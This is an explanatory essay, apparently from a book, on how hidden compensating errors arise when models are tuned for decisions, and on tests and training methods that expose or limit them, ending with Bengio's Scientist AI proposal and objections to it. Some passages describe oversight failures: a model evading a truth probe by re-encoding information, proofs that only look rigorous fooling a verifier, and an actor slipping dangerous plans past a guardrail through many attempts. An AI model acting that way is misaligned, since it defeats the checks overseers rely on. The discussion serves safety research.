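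*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a more direct approach. A trained verifier grades each proof step by step, and the model assesses its own proof. The reward is higher when the model admits a flaw than when it falsely claims that the proof is correct, just as the squared-error reward is higher when the model states low confidence in a doubtful answer. But the verifier is itself a learned model, so a proof that only looks rigorous could again get a high reward. DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the faults the verifier reported were real, but this check doesn't catch faults the verifier missed.

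## How can hidden errors be found and prevented?

Any check on a model can miss something. A proof verifier, for example, can pass a flawed argument that looks rigorous. But different tests miss different errors, so an engineer can choose a test that suits the error she suspects. Errors are hard to find in the heating controller without an indoor thermometer because two of them cancel out. The installer set the heat loss at 250 watts per degree instead of 200, but the radiator delivers only 80% of the heat ordered, so the house still gets the right amount.

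### Testing a controller

The simplest test is to measure the model's prediction error on data that the system did not produce, such as another controller's record. This reveals errors that do not appear in data from the system's own actions. For example, if the other controller applies $u = -2x$, the false two-number model (2.4, 1.0) predicts $0.4x$, but the process produces $0.2x$.

The same test can miss the installer's error. Suppose the outside data come from an identical flat with the same kind of radiator. The false model would still match the log exactly, at 5,000 watts for a difference of 20 degrees, because the log records the heat ordered, not the heat delivered. Average error can also mislead, since it can be low despite a large mistake in rare conditions, or high because of conditions in which the system never operates.

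Forcing the system to take unusual actions fills gaps in the data, but the system performs worse during the test. An engineer learns most from actions for which rival models make very different predictions. Here, her test has to bypass the radiator, because the radiator compensates for the model's error. If she plugs in a portable heater that gives off 1,000 watts, the room warms by 5 degrees, while the false model predicts 4. Ordering 3,000 watts from the radiator when it is 0 °C outside would not reveal the error. The model predicts 12 °C, and a thermometer in the room would also read 12 °C, since the radiator delivers only 2,400 watts and the room loses 200 watts for each degree it is warmer than outside. Forced actions also give no information about actions that are too dangerous to try.

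Another test is to keep the model and change the objective. The false two-number model fails when the target moves from 0 to 10. The heating controller passes if the owner asks for 22 °C, because it orders 5,500 watts, the radiator delivers 4,400 and the room reaches 22 °C. But it fails if she uses its value of $k$ to decide whether to insulate. For work that cuts heat loss by a tenth, the model predicts a saving of 25 watts per degree, but the real saving is 20. A new objective therefore exposes an error only if it depends on the wrong quantity and not on whatever cancels the error. Failure also doesn't prove that the model is wrong, since a planner may do badly at a new task for other reasons.

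The most direct test of the installer's work is to compare an intermediate quantity in the model with a measurement. At 0 °C outside, the model's estimate of the room's heat loss is 5,000 watts, but a heat meter on the radiator reads 4,000. This test works only if somebody thinks to check that quantity and can measure it. It is harder to apply to a neural network, whose internal numbers may not correspond to anything an engineer could measure.

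### Testing a language model

Developers who have kept the base model can compare it with the tuned version under the same conditions. They need to compare answers to individual questions as well as total scores. If tuning corrects 10% of the answers but makes another 5% wrong, accuracy rises by 5 points, and the total score doesn't show that any answers got worse. Those newly wrong answers are the best places to look for hidden knowledge.

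Some of the changes will be due to chance. A model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time goes from right to wrong in 16% of pairs of samples, even without any training in between, so the researcher also has to compare the base model with itself. Even a careful comparison can't reveal errors that both versions share, such as a misconception common in the training text. It also can't show which stage of training caused a change unless the developer saved a version after each one.

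A probe trained on a model's internal activations, using statements labelled true or false, can reveal information missing from the model's answers. If the probe classifies a statement as false when the model's answer is that it is true, the activations may contain more accurate information than the answer. But the probe learns whatever distinction the labels make, so if the labellers accepted persuasive falsehoods, it may detect persuasiveness instead of truth. Finding the information also doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the answer changes.

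Li and colleagues used probes on Llama 2 and its tuned version to predict each model's upcoming tokens from the other's activations. The predictions were more accurate from the base model's activations than from the tuned model's. This suggests that the tuned model writes a narrower range of text, most of which the base model can already predict.

Using a probe during training can make the probe unreliable. Two networks can give identical answers while storing the same information in different forms, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. If developers reward a model for passing the probe, the model may become honest, or it may store the information in a form that the probe can't read, because both results receive the same reward.

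### Fitting with the decision in mind

Hindsight ratings and rewards for honest confidence prevent some errors by penalising them. Other methods add prediction accuracy to the training objective, alongside decision quality.

A test problem in *TaskMet* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows what such methods have to achieve. The task is to pick the most valuable of 50 items. Each item has a known feature $x$ between −1 and 1 and a value of $10x^3 - 6.5x$, which the system predicts with a straight line, $\theta x$, so its predictions can't be right everywhere. The best-fitting line has a slope of −0.5, so the system picks the item with the lowest $x$, which is usually the worst of the 50. With any positive slope, it would pick the item with the highest $x$, which is usually the best.

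The most principled solution is to choose the best-fitting model among those that lead to the right decisions, as the research on optimal decisions from wrong models proposed:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i) \quad \text{subject to the decision condition}$$

In the 50-item problem, the condition is that the slope be positive. The best-fitting line has a mean squared error of about 2.29. A line that rises very slightly leads to good decisions with an error of about 2.37, only about 4% higher. In problems with many steps, the condition depends on the unknown value function, so nobody can apply it directly. The 9% gain in the simulated Trondheim house came from tuning a fitted model instead, so it does not measure how much imposing the condition would help.

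TaskMet tries to reach a similar result by learning which prediction errors matter. It fits the model with a weighted squared error,

$$L_{\text{pred}}(\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[(f_\theta(x)-y)^{\top}\Lambda_\phi(x)\,(f_\theta(x)-y)\right]$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the prediction, $y$ the true value and $\Lambda_\phi(x)$ a matrix of weights called the *metric*. A second network produces the metric, and its parameters $\phi$ are chosen to minimise the task loss of the fitted model:

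$$\min_\phi\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta^*(\phi)) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{pred}}(\theta,\phi)$$

The task changes only how much weight each error gets, and the predictor still learns by fitting the data. In the 50-item problem, heavy weights on the items with $x$ near 1 tilt the fitted line upwards. If the model family contains the true model and there are enough data, any metric that gives weight to every error leads to the true model.

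To improve the metric, the algorithm has to calculate how a small change in the weights would alter the fitted model. This calculation is

$$\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \phi} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{pred}}}{\partial \theta^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{pred}}}{\partial \theta\,\partial \phi}$$

The first matrix has a row and a column for every parameter of the predictor, so it is enormous for a large network. Bansal and colleagues use an iterative method that avoids computing the full matrix, but every update of the metric still requires a nearly fitted predictor.

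They compared TaskMet with other methods on the 50-item problem, choosing websites for advertisements, and choosing shares. In the table, a decision quality of 1 means choosing as well as with perfect information, and 0 means choosing at random. Errors for advertising and shares are in units of 0.0001.

| Training | 50 items, quality | 50 items, error | Advertising, quality | Advertising, error | Shares, quality | Shares, error |
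|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | −0.96 | 2.30 | 0.54 | 4.3 | 0.33 | 4.0 |
| Tuning | 0.61 | 2.89 | 0.91 | 72 | 0.25 | about 8,000 |
| Tuning plus prediction loss | 0.62 | 2.41 | 0.81 | 8.1 | 0.34 | 5.2 |
| TaskMet | 0.96 | 2.89 | 0.83 | 9.7 | 0.33 | 4.7 |

On the 50 items, TaskMet's decisions were nearly perfect, but its prediction error was as large as pure tuning's and well above the 2.37 that good decisions require. Its metric was good enough for the task but lost more accuracy than necessary. In the other two problems, TaskMet's error was far below pure tuning's. A plain sum of the two losses did about as well there, but it was unreliable on the 50 items, and the designer had to choose how much weight to give the prediction loss.

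The designer can also inspect the metric, an advantage the table does not show. In a version of Cart Pole with irrelevant numbers added to the state, TaskMet learned to give the highest weight to the angle of the pole. Low weights show where training penalised errors least, and so where to test the model before using it for something else. But training can be unstable. Bansal and colleagues warn that the metric can collapse and that the predictions may then never recover. In reinforcement learning, the method also adds a third nested problem, because the value function has to be fitted to the model.

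### Limiting or guiding the tuning

A designer may already have a fitted model that she trusts, or one that gradient-based training can't adjust. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DFF*, leave such a model as it is and train a small network to correct its output. If $\hat c_i$ is the original prediction for item $i$, the corrected one is

$$\tilde c_i = \phi_i(x)\,\hat c_i \qquad \text{with} \qquad 1-\epsilon \le \phi_i(x) \le 1+\epsilon$$

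Training sets the multipliers $\phi_i$ to minimise regret. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, no prediction can change by more than 20%. The root-mean-square error can rise by at most $\epsilon$ times the root-mean-square size of the original predictions, so if that size is 10, the error can rise by at most 2.

The researchers tried the method on data from DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company that had to divide a subsidy budget among 105 cities. The company's fitted model had a regret of 2.54% and a mean squared error of 0.45. The correction lowered regret to 2.39% and raised the error only to 0.49. A neural network tuned without the limit had almost the same regret, 2.40%, but an error of 2.04. Its predictions also formed one peak, while the real values formed two. In a second test, the correction lowered the regret of a simulation model from 2.79% to 2.11% and barely changed its prediction error.

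Yang and colleagues found that regret levelled off once $\epsilon$ exceeded 0.2, while prediction error kept rising. This suggests that much of the error produced by free tuning does not help to reduce regret. But the limit keeps predictions near those of the original model, which may itself be wrong. In one of their share-selection problems, the corrected model had a higher regret (15.97%) than a different network that was fitted without correction (14.46%).

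The method also allows small compensated errors. With a limit of 20%, the heating installer could have raised $k$ from 200 only to 240, and the room would have reached 19.2 °C instead of 20 °C. That is a smaller error than before, and the slightly cold room would have given someone a reason to check the radiator. Many corrections at the limit are a reason to suspect a fault elsewhere.

Training one network to reduce both prediction loss and decision loss creates another difficulty. Training calculates a gradient for each loss, which gives the direction in which that loss increases fastest and how steeply it increases. In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) found that the prediction gradient was typically 10 to 1,000 times larger than the decision gradient and often pointed the opposite way. Adding the two gradients can therefore make decisions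 worse.

Suppose the prediction gradient is $(100, 0)$ and the decision gradient is $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Their sum is $(99.4, 0.8)$, and a step that follows it reduces the prediction loss but increases the decision loss. Jeon and colleagues first scale both gradients to length 1, giving $u_{\text{pred}}$ and $u_{\text{dec}}$, and then combine them:

$$g = m\,\frac{\alpha\,u_{\text{pred}} + u_{\text{dec}}}{\left\lVert \alpha\,u_{\text{pred}} + u_{\text{dec}}\right\rVert}$$

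The length $m$ is the geometric mean of the two original lengths. With $\alpha$ at 1, the example gives the direction $(0.4, 0.8)$, which lies halfway between the two gradients. A small enough step then reduces both losses. One version of the method keeps $\alpha$ at 1, while another starts it near 1 and lowers it towards zero after about 50 passes through the data.

On an advertising problem, regret (0 is best, 1 is worst) was 0.425 for fitting, 0.163 for tuning and 0.102 for the version with constant $\alpha$. On a harder version of the problem, it was 0.577, 0.387 and 0.278 respectively. The improvements were smaller for shares, and a plain weighted sum of the losses did slightly better in one of the knapsack problems. Results also varied a lot between the ten runs. The method needs no extra network, but it needs exact gradients of the decision loss, which many problems do not have.

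Jeon and colleagues judged their method by regret, so their results don't show whether it also prevents false predictions. There is particular reason to doubt that the version with falling $\alpha$ does, because the last part of its training is almost pure tuning. Prediction accuracy helps the search get started, but nothing prevents the model from becoming a less accurate description of the process later.

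### Mixing text prediction into reinforcement learning

For language models, the usual way to combine the two aims is to keep training on ordinary text during reinforcement learning. In the notation of the KL-penalised objective, the developer maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[r(x)\right] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log\pi(x)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a body of pre-training text and $\gamma$ determines how much predicting it counts. OpenAI used this objective for InstructGPT, an early assistant that Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues described in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). Human-feedback training had worsened the model's results on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in text greatly reduced these losses without lowering the ratings,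 and worked better than a stronger KL penalty, though some losses remained. The cost was the extra computation for the text at every update.

The added text term moves the tuned probabilities only part of the way back towards the frequencies in the documents. In the earlier example with two answers, tuning raised the probability of the first from 0.7 to 0.95. If the first answer follows in 70% of documents, adding the term lowers its probability to about 0.81 with $\gamma$ at 1, and to about 0.74 with $\gamma$ at 5.

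This calculation assumes that the network gives the same probabilities in a document and in a conversation. If it gives an answer a probability of 0.7 on a web page but still gives it 0.95 when a user asks, a test on ordinary text will miss the overconfidence in conversation. To prevent this, developers would have to include prediction tasks in conversational format with outcomes that someone can check.

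### Keeping the predictor separate

The trade-off might disappear if one network made the predictions and another chose the actions. Li and colleagues suggest a system that decides when to use each, with the predictor serving as a simulator to help the other network choose. Some alignment researchers make the related complaint that human-feedback training overwrites the original predictor instead of keeping it as a separate part of the finished system.

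Keeping a copy of the base model is easy, but that model predicts what people write. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose a predictor of the world itself, which they call Scientist AI. It would generate causal theories to explain the data, use them to estimate the probabilities of answers, and have no goals to pursue. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the idea formally. Their predictor $Q$ should approximate

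$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_0(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}_n)$$

where $y$ is a statement, $x$ the context, $P_0$ the probabilities assumed before seeing any evidence and $\mathcal{D}_n$ a fixed set of observations.

Before training, the developer rewrites most text as a record of who claimed what. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data record that the company made the statement but leave open whether the product is safe. During training, the predictor must consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation for why somebody made it. This is meant to teach the predictor to assess claims instead of imitating the people who make them. Bengio and colleagues set requirements for the rewriting but do not provide a finished algorithm.

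The proposal also requires *consequence-invariant* training, which never rewards or selects a predictor because of what its answers bring about. Developers therefore cannot use human approval as a reward or choose between saved versions by their accuracy after release. Selecting for accuracy after release could favour a predictor that causes the events it forecasts. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail may start a run on it. The predictor is allowed to forecast the effects of publishing its own answer, but those effects can be used only as data for a later training run.

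Separate code decides what to do with the forecasts. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement by the non-profit that Bengio helps to lead, says that this code would handle actions such as searching and using tools. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much. For example, raising the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the odds by about ten.

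For harms that require many coordinated false predictions, Bengio and colleagues derive the bound

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

Before training favours some predictors over others, the share that are dangerous can differ between levels of training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest such share, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most by which training can multiply it. If one predictor in a million is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most 100, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. The guarantee is stronger when both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they should be, because coordinated deception is rare among possible predictors and training does not directly reward it. Their argument is plausible, but it does not rest on measurements from a trained system.

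### Objections to separation

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems limited to prediction will lose to systems that act. Part of the argument is economic. If a human check takes half the time needed to decide, even an infinitely fast predictor can at most double the speed, so companies will be tempted to remove the human. Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose which data to collect and how much computation to spend on each question. For example, a medical trial that adapts to its early results may reach a conclusion with a fraction of the patients.

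The economic argument is strong, and making the predictor safer does not rebut it. The argument about learning is less damaging to the proposal, because a system can choose informative experiments without being trained on the profits that follow. Code outside the predictor could select the experiments, much as an engineer adds small variations to a controller's actions. But a system rewarded for reducing its own prediction error could also choose easy questions or make the world more predictable, so the reward for choosing experiments would also have to be designed carefully.

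A fitted predictor also has errors of its own. Vafa's taxi-route networks had incoherent maps even though nobody had trained them on reward. Bengio and colleagues' safety guarantee doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation. They acknowledge that the data may not contain enough information to recognise every hazard, and that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words. *AI Safety* therefore treats the predictor as one part of a wider system of safeguards. If people act on the forecasts, retraining also brings back the problem of data that the system has helped to shape.

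The hardest objection is that an actor that chooses the plan with the best forecast will tend to choose one that the predictor overrates, even if no reward ever reaches the predictor. A guardrail has the same problem. If it wrongly passes 1% of dangerous plans and its errors are independent, an actor that proposes 300 dangerous plans has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. An actor trained to get its plans approved could do so with far fewer attempts. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover the safety of agents built on top of their predictor.

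Some alignment researchers reply that sufficient accuracy limits the damage. If the predictor's probability for every possible outcome of a plan is within 1 percentage point of the truth, it stays within that limit however long the actor searched before choosing the plan. But the limit has to hold for the chosen plan, and a low average error doesn't guarantee that. An average error of 1 point over 1,000 plans could mean perfect forecasts for 990 of them and completely wrong ones for the other 10, and a search for the plan with the best predicted outcome may well end at one of those 10.

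Designers can reduce the pressure to exploit prediction errors by limiting how many plans the actor may compare, keeping the actor close to familiar actions, or requiring a wide safety margin. Each of these methods also rules out some good plans. Refitting the predictor removes errors that the actor has already exploited, but only after they have caused harm.
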